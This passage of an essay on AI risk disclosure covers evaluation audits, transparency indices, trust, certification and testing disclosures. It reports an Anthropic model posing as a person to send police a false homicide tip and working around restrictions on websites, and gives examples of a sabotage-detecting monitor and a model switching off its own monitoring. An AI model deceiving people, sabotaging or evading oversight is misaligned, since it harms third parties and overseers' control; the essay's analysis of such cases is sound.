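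They first reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI, from which they drew 730 recommendations. They also interviewed 12 people, seven in technical roles and five in policy. From this they developed four signals, each of which answers a question about a published score:

- **Reproducibility:** Could someone else repeat the test? The website checks for basic settings, such as how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers.
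- **Completeness:** How much of the recommended documentation exists? The website looks for 28 items, including the test's purpose and its known limitations.
- **Provenance:** Did the developer or an outsider report the score?
- **Comparability:** Do scores from different testers or set-ups differ by more than 5%, and if so, which settings differ?

Each score is also linked to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, a smaller set. A reader who saw only the short name might think the model had answered the full MATH set.

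Nearly all the technical interviewees, and most of the policy ones, wanted to know whether a test could be repeated. Completeness mattered mainly to people who had to use a score in a decision. All the policy interviewees asked who had reported the score, and they also wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. The website therefore presents the same record in two ways.

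| Signal | Summary view | Research view |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" | A list of the missing settings |
| Comparability | A plain-language warning about comparing the scores | The size of the difference and the settings that may explain it |
| How to read the score | "Higher scores rank higher" | The scoring rule, its range and details of any AI model that graded the answers |

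The summary view opens first and states what each test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. A regulator who sees that nobody documented the prompts can switch to the research view or ask an adviser to investigate.

Interviewees liked the website, and one said the time it saved was "huge". But Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether people use it correctly, so the interviews are better evidence that people want the website than that they understand it.

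The completeness signal measures whether documentation exists but not how good it is, and the fixed 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. If two testers each gave a different set of 100 questions to a model that gets 80% right on average, the model's two scores would differ by more than five points about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

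In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers and designed a short form that a developer fills in about one model. The form lists the languages and kinds of input the developer tested, each score with its prompting method, and any outside risk assessments. Naming the languages tested is useful because a model may support many languages that nobody has tested for safety.

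Dhar and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. They want each card to come with a way to challenge its claims, a named team to respond, and response deadlines. A researcher who found that the medicine chatbot made far more errors in Spanish would then know where to send the evidence and when to expect an answer.

The researchers tried the form on existing models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they filled in 11 results for knowledge, mathematics, coding and other abilities but left the safety section empty. Readers can easily see this gap on a one-page form, but they might not notice that a long technical report contains no safety results. An empty section gives readers a specific question to ask, though it doesn't prove that the developer ran no tests.

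The form is better suited to a developer about to release a model, and the website to someone comparing results from many sources.

### How complete current documents are

Reuel and colleagues used their website to audit about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For tests of AI agents, every record lacked both the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run. A specialist therefore couldn't tell whether an agent failed because it was incapable or because the testers stopped it early.

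Developers documented their tests less completely than outsiders did. For 180 combinations of model and test that both had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of all model-test combinations had results from only one party. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported results on the same measure.

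The typical test had 10.7% of the recommended documentation. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the website had a detailed description for only 211 of its 635 tests. For the others, a researcher might find some of the missing information in the original paper, but a reader who relied on the published scores would not have it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) audits whole companies, scoring 13 developers out of 100 for what they disclose about matters such as training data, risk reduction and economic impact. The average score was 40. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release.

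The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. The 2025 edition used new criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, and it assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31, though its scores also reflect the change in criteria. The evidence that disclosure was poor in 2025 is stronger than the evidence of how far it had declined.

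The scores are also out of date as a guide to particular products. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), they cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer ones have since replaced. Because the index covers many subjects, a company could score well overall while disclosing little about the risk that concerns a particular reader.

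A long report can still be incomplete. For example, a developer might publish a 300-page system card with accurate results from 60 tests, but not mention a planned test it ran out of time to do, of whether the model could switch off its own monitoring. A specialist could read the whole card without learning that nobody had tested the most important safeguard.

Developers can prevent this by publishing a list of planned tests in advance, which researchers call preregistration, and then accounting for each one in the final document. None of the records that Reuel and colleagues examined linked to such a list. A developer that can't publish its plans in advance could still include a table of every test it planned, ran, changed or abandoned, with the reasons. That table would take a page or two and might be more useful to a specialist than another 20 pages of scores.

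### One safety case for reviewers and officials

A technical reviewer and a senior official may need to read the same safety case, the reviewer to find out whether the argument holds and the official to decide what to allow. The official may have ten minutes and no training in AI.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write code for its internal systems. Its safety case relies on an automatic monitor that looks for sabotage and on engineers who approve every change. Staff staged 200 acts of sabotage, and the monitor caught 184. The technical version of one step might read:

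> We claim that the monitor flags at least 85% of sabotage attempts by version 2.1 of the agent. It flagged 184 of 200 staged attempts (92%, 95% confidence interval 87–95%). Twelve engineers wrote the attempts over two weeks and could not see the monitor's instructions. The claim depends on real attempts being no harder to detect than staged ones. We would withdraw it if we found a type of attack that the monitor regularly missed. Appendix C lists all 16 missed attempts and the two tests we abandoned.

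The official's version covers the whole case:

> We recommend letting the agent write code for our internal systems, provided an engineer approves every change. Our automatic monitor missed 16 of the 200 acts of sabotage we staged, so it is not enough by itself. The weakest part of our case is that our own staff invented the attacks, and the agent might find better ones. We advise against removing the engineers' check to save time.

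The official doesn't need the confidence interval, because the recommendation would be the same at either end. Both versions should include the assumption about staged attacks, because if it is wrong, the monitor may be much less effective than the test suggests. The official's version also mentions the monitor's failures before anything reassuring, for the reasons given earlier about framing risks in a document that argues for release.

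Important doubts are most likely to disappear from the short version, because its writer wants to be brief and may also want approval. The company can number the claims in the full case and link each sentence of the short version to the claims that support it. The technical reviewer should then read the short version before the official does. A reviewer who has studied the 16 failures will notice if "the monitor missed 8% of staged attacks" has become "testing confirmed that the monitor is effective".

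## Giving readers grounds for trust

An official who reads a one-paragraph summary of a safety case can't check the 16 missed attacks behind it, and a parent who reads a notice about doses can't repeat the 400 test questions. Both have to decide how far to trust the people who wrote what they read.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, argues that organisations should give people the means to judge whether they deserve trust, rather than try to win more of it. In her account, an organisation deserves trust in some matter if it is competent, honest and reliable. It is better for people to trust those who deserve it and be wary of everyone else, because someone who trusts a dishonest or incompetent organisation is worse off than someone who doesn't.

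A developer that accepts this argument aims for warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system or source is. If its product is poor, a good disclosure will make people trust the product less.

O'Neill also helped to write the Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which recommends that scientific information be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. Fischhoff's tests cover much of this, but assessability also requires that readers be able to judge how reliable the information is. To do that, they need to know who produced it, how qualified those people were and what they stood to gain. The notice about doses may be easy to find and understand, but a parent can't assess it without knowing that the company selling the chatbot also ran the test.

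### Why readers who know little rely on the source

In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities that managed it. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities more saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Trust had no clear connection with either judgement when people knew the hazard well.

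The likely explanation is that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. A cyclist knows traffic from experience and doesn't need a ministry's opinion of it, but few people can examine a pesticide or an AI model for themselves. The study shows a correlation, though, and people may also trust a technology's managers because they already think the technology is safe.

It is hard to give readers grounds for trusting a developer's statements about its own product, because the readers who depend on those statements most are the least able to check them, and the developer profits if they feel reassured. Much of the advice on risk communication assumes a more neutral source. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (Maxim, Mazzocchi et al., 2021), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, was written mainly for public bodies because economic considerations may influence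 what businesses tell people about risks. The review also found that researchers define trust inconsistently, so two studies that both report "higher trust" may have measured different things.

People sometimes trust a source without having judged whether it is reliable. Zhou and colleagues cite research on teenagers whose trust in chatbots came from familiarity rather than a conscious decision that the answers were correct. A paragraph about independent testing may have little effect on people who have never asked themselves whether to trust the chatbot.

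### Signals that are hard to fake

A signal helps readers judge a developer only if an honest developer is more likely to send it than a dishonest one. Let p be the reader's initial estimate that the developer is honest, h the chance that an honest developer would send the signal, and d the chance that a dishonest one would. After seeing the signal, the reader should revise the estimate to:

ph ÷ [ph + (1 − p)d]

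The table applies this formula to a reader who starts at 50%. All the chances are invented.

| Signal | Honest developer sends it | Dishonest developer sends it | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Good results from its own tests | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Good report from an outsider with full access | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Details of a serious failed test | 60% | 10% | 86% |

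A promise to take safety seriously is worthless as evidence because anyone can make it. The failed test is the strongest evidence in the table that the developer's reports can be trusted, although it could also reasonably lead a reader to trust the chatbot less.

If readers begin to reward companies for admitting faults, dishonest companies will admit to small ones to appear honest. An admission is therefore good evidence of honesty only when it harms the company's business, for example by losing a sale or delaying a release.

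### Outside review

The reviewer's access and independence limit how informative an outside review can be. A disclosure that mentions a review should state what the reviewer saw and could not see, how long the work took, who chose the reviewer, who paid, and whether the company could change the text. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face disclosed METR's time at OpenAI, its access and its limits. The statement "Independent experts have tested our model" includes none of these details, and could describe a few hours of work by a consultant who wants the company to hire them again.

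Anthropic has published a review of part of its risk report that was clearly not independent, because a Claude model wrote it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model spent 24 minutes on the review and began by stating its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." The review called the text candid and largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data, which can inflate a model's scores.

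Anthropic both wrote the report and trained its reviewer, so the review's favourable remarks deserve much less weight than its criticisms. The review was useful despite this conflict of interest, because Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, and readers learned about specific weaknesses they could ask the company about.

### Unfavourable results and corrections

Claude's review also disclosed that Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Companies seldom publish such disagreements. A regulator reading about this one can see that informed people drew different conclusions from the same evidence, which a single agreed rating would have hidden.

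Admitting a range of uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, as the experiments on official statistics found, though developers may fear that such candour will put people off. In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) tested candour by AI companies more directly, showing 270 people in the United States and 275 in China either a more or a less transparent message from a company. The more transparent message made people more willing to engage with the company's product, apparently because they thought the company was giving them substantial information and accepting responsibility. Feeling invited to take part in decisions made no clear difference.

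Xu and Dong count openness about errors as part of accepting responsibility, so their results give some support to publishing corrections. But their measure of "readiness" included confidence in using AI products and an intention to adopt them. A company that wants to sell more would welcome higher readiness whether or not its product was good. The experiment shows that transparency can attract people, but it can't show whether transparency helps them tell a good product from a bad one.

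A correction helps readers only if they can see what changed. Fortune needed archived copies to trace OpenAI's launch-day changes to the hallucination rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra. A dated note with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change would have let everyone compare the two. The developer should also send the note to anyone likely to have acted on the old figure, such as a hospital that chose the model because of it.

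### Certification marks

A certification mark shows that some organisation has judged a system against a standard. It suits readers who have no time to examine the evidence, because they need only recognise the mark and trust whoever awarded it.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether labels and seals increase trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well the system worked. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these least.

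A mark of approval can build trust only if readers already trust the body that issues it. A medicines regulator could lend its reputation to a health chatbot, but a mark from an unknown body, or from an association that the developers fund, gives a careful reader little reason to change their mind.

A certification mark that raises trust may also make people less careful. A 2026 experiment by Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues gave 644 people an AI system for identifying bacterial infestations. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study from the consultancy OwnYourAI, certification raised people's trust before they used the system and made them less vigilant, but both effects weakened once they had used it.

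Lower vigilance can cancel out the benefit of a better product. Suppose an uncertified chatbot gets 4% of answers wrong, and its wary users check 80% of its answers and catch every error in those. They will miss 8 errors in every 1,000 answers. A certified chatbot gets only 2% wrong, but if its users check just half of its answers, they will miss 10 errors in every 1,000.

Experience may correct misplaced trust when mistakes are frequent and easy to see. It won't help much with a chatbot that only rarely invents a dose and presents it as confidently as a correct one. A certification mark on such a product should therefore state its limits, for example: "Certified for general health information. Not tested on doses. Check any dose with a pharmacist." The certifier should also publish its standard, who pays it, how many products it has rejected and when it last tested this one.

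### What investors and users learn about the same product

Readers can also compare what a company tells different audiences. Anthropic gave them an unusual opportunity to do this when it filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026).

American law requires a prospectus to list the main risks to investors. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's list runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. It fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

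A user who looks for help after a bad answer from Claude can find Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, a page of just over 200 words. It explains that Claude can state falsehoods convincingly and invent quotations, and it advises users to check Claude's sources, scrutinise any high-stakes advice and not treat Claude as their only source of truth. This advice is good, and more specific than "AI can make mistakes". But the page covers only wrong answers, while the prospectus describes many other risks that could matter to people who use Claude or are affected by it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of them.

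| What Anthropic told investors | Who else might need to know |
|---|---|
| Increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | A business that lets Claude act in its accounts without approval |
| Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline" | A deployer that relies on Anthropic's safety tests |
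| Insurers may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident | Anyone who would expect compensation |
| AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Regulators and voters |

The help page doesn't contradict any of this. It covers one question, and someone who wants a recipe doesn't need a paragraph on insurance. Anthropic also publishes its system cards and risk reports. The omission matters more to users who are about to let Claude send emails or make payments. They need to know that a model might take an action nobody asked for, which the page's advice about checking quotations doesn't cover.

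Some differences between what a company tells investors and what it tells users are harder to defend. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, took six risks from an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus and looked for them on the company's other public pages. Only the risk of false answers was explained to users in the same detail. Four appeared in a weaker form or on research pages that users were unlikely to visit, and one appeared only in the prospectus. By Ball's account, Anthropic told investors that minors had got past its age checks, but its page on those checks explained how they worked without mentioning this. That fact is more useful to a parent deciding whether to rely on the checks than to most shareholders.

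Ball chose the six risks and gave only half marks for anything on a research page, so the overall score of 6 out of 12 partly reflects those choices. The age-check example doesn't depend on the scoring.

The prospectus is also shaped by the company's interests, so it shouldn't be treated as the honest version and everything else as marketing. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, which gives them the same reason to include everything as a surgeon who lists 156 risks of a back operation. They also describe harm as a cost to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the document and never mentions people losing their skills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that even here Anthropic plays down the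 danger and treats most alignment problems as ordinary.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could cause everyone else. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this idea some support because it identifies the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. But few lay people would probably read a long public statement. Parents would benefit more from one added sentence on the page about age checks.

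Disclosure is consistent when no audience gets a more reassuring picture than another on a point that affects its decisions, even if some audiences get more detail. A developer can check this by comparing its statements about each risk in the prospectus, system card, help page and sales material. Anthropic told general readers on its launch page for Claude Fable 5.2 that the model had strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while it warned investors in its prospectus that safeguards might fail to prevent misuse. Both statements can be true, and "strong safeguards, which can still fail" would have suited either audience.

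### A false murder tip and a late disclosure

A disclosure can be accurate, clear and still too late. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model had posed as someone with knowledge of the case, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The main dates come from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*:

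- **18 July:** the model submits the tip.
- **More than two months later:** Anthropic discovers it.
- **7 October:** Anthropic tells the police.
- **9 October:** the police issue a public statement.

Anthropic reported the same day, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tip had ended up as spam and doesn't seem to have diverted any detectives.

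Fortune reported in October that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Most of the 81 days between the tip and the warning passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. If the company found it more than two months after 18 July, it told the police within about 19 days of finding it. A faster press office could have shortened only those last days. The longer delay was a failure of monitoring, which raises a concern about Anthropic's other disclosures. When a developer reports that it found no harmful actions in some period, readers need to know how long such actions usually take to discover.

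Anthropic may well be right that the tip did little harm, but the police were in a better position to judge. They knew whether a detective had followed it up and whether it could have thrown suspicion on a real person. Murder investigators also need to know at once when evidence is false, because they can't put off decisions based on it until a company finishes its inquiry.

A company can reasonably wait before announcing an incident, because if it doesn't yet understand the cause, it may get the facts wrong and have to retract what it said. It can avoid most of this problem by disclosing in stages. It should tell the affected people what it knows as soon as it has confirmed that something happened, then publish a fuller account after investigating. Every incident report should give the dates when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when it told those affected, so that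 readers can see how long each step took.

### Leaving something out openly

Developers can have good reasons to leave something out, but each reason usually covers less than the whole story.

| Reason | What to leave out | What can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Steps that would let someone repeat an attack or make a weapon | What kind of weakness it was, how serious it was and whether it still exists |
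| Privacy | Names, conversations and details that could identify someone | A paraphrase, or the number of people affected |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and code | Test results, failures and the reasoning behind the conclusion |

Trade secrecy is the weakest of these reasons because it mainly benefits the company, and the company's customers need to know about failed safety tests.

Besides the description and reason that California's law requires, readers need to know who has seen the full version and whether it would change the conclusion. A good notice of an omission might read like this invented one:

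> We have left out most details of one incident, in which a model under test switched off part of our monitoring. Publishing them now would show others how to do the same. We expect to fix the weakness by March and will publish the details once we have. Two outside reviewers have read the full account. We paid them but could not edit their statement, which follows. One of them thinks the incident makes our conclusion less certain.

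The notice describes what happened in general terms, so readers can judge how much it matters. The promised date gives them something to check later.

A developer can use any of these reasons to hide bad news, because it decides what counts as dangerous or secret, and the most embarrassing facts are often also sensitive. Anthropic, for example, redacted an entire incident from its risk report. Claude, which reviewed the report, considered the incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were aligned. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

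An outside reviewer reduces this problem, especially one who can disagree publicly and does not depend on the developer for future work. A developer can also agree in advance to let the reviewer decide whether an abstract version is safe to publish.

O'Neill also argues that people may write less frankly when they know outsiders will read everything, so a demand for complete openness can produce bland, uninformative records. A safety team that expects every internal message to be published might stop recording its doubts. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep some internal discussion private, but that reason doesn't justify withholding test results or information about harm that has already happened.

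## Testing whether a disclosure works

A parent may have good reason to trust the notice about doses and still misread it. The writer can't discover such a misreading by rereading the draft, because a sentence usually looks clear to someone who already knows what it means. Fischhoff told Fleck that people exaggerate how well they understand one another, and called releasing untested messages "a kind of public health malpractice".

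A full test of a disclosure has five stages. A few people think aloud as they read the draft, others search it for a fact, others explain it in their own words, and others use it to make a decision. After release, the developer monitors what happens. The early stages cost little and expose the worst faults, so developers should run them before paying for a trial with hundreds of people.

### Thinking aloud and searching

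In a think-aloud test, a person reads the draft and says whatever comes to mind. Fischhoff says this costs essentially nothing and always produces surprises. The tester recruits a few people from each audience, keeps quiet while they read, and notes where they stop, go back or get something wrong. A parent might think, for example, that "between 1 and 4 of every 100 answers could be harmful" means that up to four children in 100 come to harm.

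A test with five readers has an 87% chance of exposing a problem that affects a third of the audience, but only a 41% chance of exposing one that affects a tenth. The test can't show how common a problem is. It also can't show whether anyone would read the notice at home, since people pay more attention when a researcher is sitting beside them.

Focus groups are a popular alternative, but the FDA guide notes that members influence one another, so statistical analysis must treat each group as one case. Six groups of eight people provide six observations, not 48.

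In a search task, the tester asks participants a question that the document answers, such as "Has anyone tested this chatbot on questions written by parents?" The tester records how many find the answer, how long they take and where they look first. The task detects facts that are present but badly placed.

Search tasks have a weakness, because participants given one know there is something to find. According to the FDA guide, most American patients receive an information sheet with their prescription, but few can find what they need in it "or even try". Testers should therefore give some participants only an everyday problem, such as working out a child's dose, and watch whether they open the safety page at all.

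Test participants should also see the product with its advertising in place. In one experiment in the FDA's *Consumer Research on Labeling, Nutrition, Diet, and Health*, people were less likely to look at a snack's nutrition label when the packet advertised added vitamins. A "clinically tested" banner might similarly stop parents from opening the safety page.

### Explaining the disclosure in their own words

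In a comprehension test, people explain what the disclosure means and how it applies to a case it doesn't mention. Open questions are better than multiple choice, which can give the answer away. The tester should decide beforehand which answers are correct and how many people must give them for the disclosure to pass.

In an experiment on health claims for foods, the FDA counted a labelling scheme as effective only if people's ratings of the scientific evidence behind the claims followed the true order from strongest to weakest. Without such a criterion, a developer eager to release an AI system could call almost any result a pass.

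Control questions make the test more informative. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (2025) used an invented product, Viadin H, so that participants would have no existing beliefs about it. Each participant saw one of four labels about the heart or brain, then said how likely the product was to prevent or treat various diseases. The questions about cancer and osteoporosis were controls, because none of the labels mentioned those diseases. If a heart label had also increased belief that the product prevented cancer, it would have been creating general enthusiasm for the product.

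A developer could ask parents who have read the notice about doses whether they would check the chatbot's answer about storing tablets. If the notice makes them as suspicious of that answer as of one about doses, they have learned to distrust the chatbot in general.

People can also understand a statement and see no reason to act on it. The trade magazine MM+M reported on a pooled analysis of several studies of the American disclaimer for dietary supplements. The analysis found that the disclaimer had no effect on how safe people thought a supplement was, and that many dismissed it as legal protection for the manufacturer, though they might have scored full marks in a quiz on its wording.

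### Comparing readers' choices with informed ones

A decision test applies Fischhoff's comprehensibility standard. The tester works out what each kind of reader would choose if fully informed, given their aims, then finds out what those readers would choose after seeing the draft.

Eggers and Fischhoff (2004), in *Setting Policies for Consumer Communications*, tested the confusing disclaimer on saw palmetto, an herb taken for prostate symptoms. In their model, a man with symptoms can see a doctor, take the herb or do nothing. The cause may be benign enlargement of the prostate, cancer or something else. The researchers asked potential users to interpret several labels, then used the answers to predict good and bad choices. *Non-Persuasive Communication* (Fischhoff, 2008) gives these predictions, and the last column is derived from them.

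| Label | Should take it and does | Should take it but doesn't | Shouldn't take it but does | Shouldn't take it and doesn't | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No health claim | 3% | 30% | 2% | 65% | 68% |
| Health claim | 20% | 13% | 45% | 22% | 42% |
| Health claim 1 and disclaimer | 19% | 14% | 40% | 27% | 46% |
| Health claim 2 and disclaimer | 32% | 1% | 2% | 65% | 97% |

A third of the men should take the herb, whatever the label. The health claim alone raises the share who take it from 5% to 65%, but men who shouldn't take it are at least as likely to do so as men who should. With the claim, 67% of the first group take the herb (45 out of 67), compared with 61% of the second (20 out of 33). Adding the disclaimer lowers these figures to 60% and 58%. The disclaimer makes men slightly more cautious but hardly helps them tell whether the herb suits them.

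In his 2011 slides, Fischhoff explains this distinction using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they act. Only the label with claim 2 greatly improves men's ability to tell the situations apart. With that label, 97% of the men who should take the herb do so, compared with only 3% of the others.

The slides identify the claims only by number, so the table shows how much a label can matter but not which words caused the difference. They recommend putting numbers for the benefits and risks of each option side by side. Their example reports relief in 74 of every 100 men who took saw palmetto and 51 of every 100 who took a placebo.

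Counting right choices treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are. Fischhoff recommends weighting them. Suppose that missing a useful product is w times as bad as taking an unsuitable one. The total harm per 100 men is then:

- no claim: 2 + 30w
- health claim: 45 + 13w
- claim 1 and disclaimer: 40 + 14w
- claim 2 and disclaimer: 2 + w

The last label is best for any positive w. Assuming the second and third rows use the same claim, adding the disclaimer to the first claim reduces harm if w is below 5 and increases it if w is above 5. A policymaker who cares mainly about men missing out on relief could therefore reasonably reject the disclaimer, even though it slightly increases the number of right choices.

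Weighting wrong choices by the harm they cause also explains how the disclaimer could appear harmless even though 40% of men would wrongly choose to take the herb. Most of them would presumably only waste money, since none of the men in the study would have relied on the herb for long. If the same disclaimer appeared on a supplement that reacts badly with a common heart medicine, a similar share of wrong choices could include people in danger, and the disclaimer would fail.

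A label can also work for most people but fail one group. Eggers and Fischhoff (2007), in *A Behavioral Decision Research Approach Applied to FDA Decision Making*, examined a label for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug that its maker wanted to sell without a prescription. They worked out the best choice for various hypothetical consumers and what each would do by following the label. Some would take the drug even though their risk of heart disease was outside the intended range, and others would turn it down even though it could help them.

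These errors were more likely among people with several risk factors, particularly women under 55 who smoked. Following the label correctly would lead these people to make these errors, so clearer print would not have helped.

A decision test still relies on hypothetical choices and on the tester's judgement of what an informed person would do. It should also cover what people do in place of whatever they give up. The FDA guide gives the example of roping off a slippery floor, after which the evaluator has to check whether people take a safer route. Similarly, parents who give up the chatbot might turn to an online forum that is wrong more often.

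### Why liking, perceived clarity and stated trust mislead

Asking people whether a disclosure was clear, whether they liked it and whether it affected them is easy, but their answers can be unreliable. In a small exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short passages of advice and rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was between 3.23 and 3.40 for passages with a disclaimer, depending on its position and style, and 3.12 for passages that had no disclaimer.

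Some of Todkar's participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and became more confident in the information. So if trust rises after a warning, people may have noticed the developer's candour, or they may have misunderstood the warning.

The FDA guide gives reasons to be wary of what people say about themselves. They may want to please the researcher or look sensible, and they are poor judges of how much they know. Their stated intentions are also unreliable predictors of what they will do, especially when vague. For example, a plan to give blood at 3:15 today predicts behaviour better than a general wish to help others. A tester should therefore ask a parent, "What would you do next with this answer?" rather than "Would you be careful?"

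People can like something more while judging it less accurately. In the snack experiment, the vitamin claim made people more likely to choose the product and think it healthy, but less likely to identify which product was healthier.

These measures are still useful alongside a test of performance. A parent who finds a notice irritating may close it next time, and a writer can use low clarity ratings to find which paragraph to revise. Zhou and colleagues found that their warnings lowered trust without making people surer when to rely on a chatbot. They suggest judging such warnings by whether users recognise when to verify an answer, compare it with another source or put off a decision.

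The best evidence that a disclosure works is an outcome that participants can't misreport to please anyone. Fischhoff's 2008 slides describe a randomised trial of a DVD about sexual health for teenage girls. Compared with printed materials, the DVD led to more reported condom use and fewer chlamydia infections. The infection result is stronger evidence because the researchers tested for chlamydia, while some girls might have exaggerated their condom use.

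### How many people a trial needs

To find out whether one version works better than another, a tester randomly assigns people to read one or the other and compares the results. For an outcome such as an average test score, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d² ≈ 21 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

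| Difference (d) | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The effect Zhou and colleagues planned for | 84 |
| 0.45 | Their structured warnings compared with a disclaimer | 104 |
| 0.26 | Health-specific cards compared with general ones | 311 |
| 0.21 | Cards with and without an explanation of how chatbots work | 477 |
| 0.1 | A change of a few words, perhaps | 2,100 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. Zhou and colleagues planned for about 90 people per group to allow for a more conservative statistical test. They recruited 540 people to allow for dropouts and careless answers, and excluded 40 who failed an attention check.

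Their experiment was large enough for its main comparison but not for the smaller ones. With 384 people split about equally, it had roughly a 72% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.26 and a 54% chance of detecting one of 0.21. It found no clear effect from explaining how chatbots work, but because it could easily have missed one, this is weak evidence that such explanations are useless.

A developer with a small budget should compare versions that differ substantially, such as a disclaimer and a notice that names an action, and settle minor wording by listening to people think aloud. A company with millions of users can test small changes, which may be worthwhile because a slight improvement could affect thousands of people.

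A test that measures the share of people who choose correctly needs about 470 people per group to detect a rise from 60% to 70%. Twenty per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the two saw palmetto claims, 46% and 97%.

Comparing subgroups requires a larger sample. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a warning has a larger effect on novices than on people who know about AI, and the two effects differ by 0.5. Even with equal numbers of each, the developer needs about 336 people per version, four times as many as for a simple comparison. If the effects differ by only 0.25, it needs more than 1,300 per version. The developer should decide in advance which subgroup matters most, such as parents who read little English, and recruit extra people from it. Otherwise, a good average could hide a failure like the one with the statin label.

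### Monitoring after release

Even a disclosure that passed every test may change before it reaches readers. The FDA guide warns that teachers often adapt a tested lesson for their pupils and are more likely to weaken than improve it. A deployer might similarly shorten the notice about doses to fit a phone screen and cut the advice to ask a pharmacist. Developers should regularly check what deployers display.

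Readers may also get used to a notice and stop reading it, and a developer can't detect this in a single test session. Over several months, the developer can track how many users open the link to the test results and how many report a wrong dose. The developer should also repeat the comprehension test when the model or its uses change.

Usage records are easy to misinterpret. The FDA guide mentions a finding that diners who read calorie information on menus ate lower-calorie meals than those who said they had not looked. Concern about nutrition may have led diners both to read the information and to choose lower-calorie meals. Parents who open a safety page may likewise already be more careful, so comparing them with other parents can't show that the page works.

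To tell whether a new notice changes users' behaviour, a developer can first give it to a random half of them. If that is impossible, it can compare behaviour before and after the change, but something else, such as a new model released the same week, could explain any difference. Monitoring also misses harm that nobody reports or connects with the chatbot. It seldom shows why people behave as they do, so an unexpected result is a reason to go back to a few readers and ask them.

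### Matching the repair to the failure

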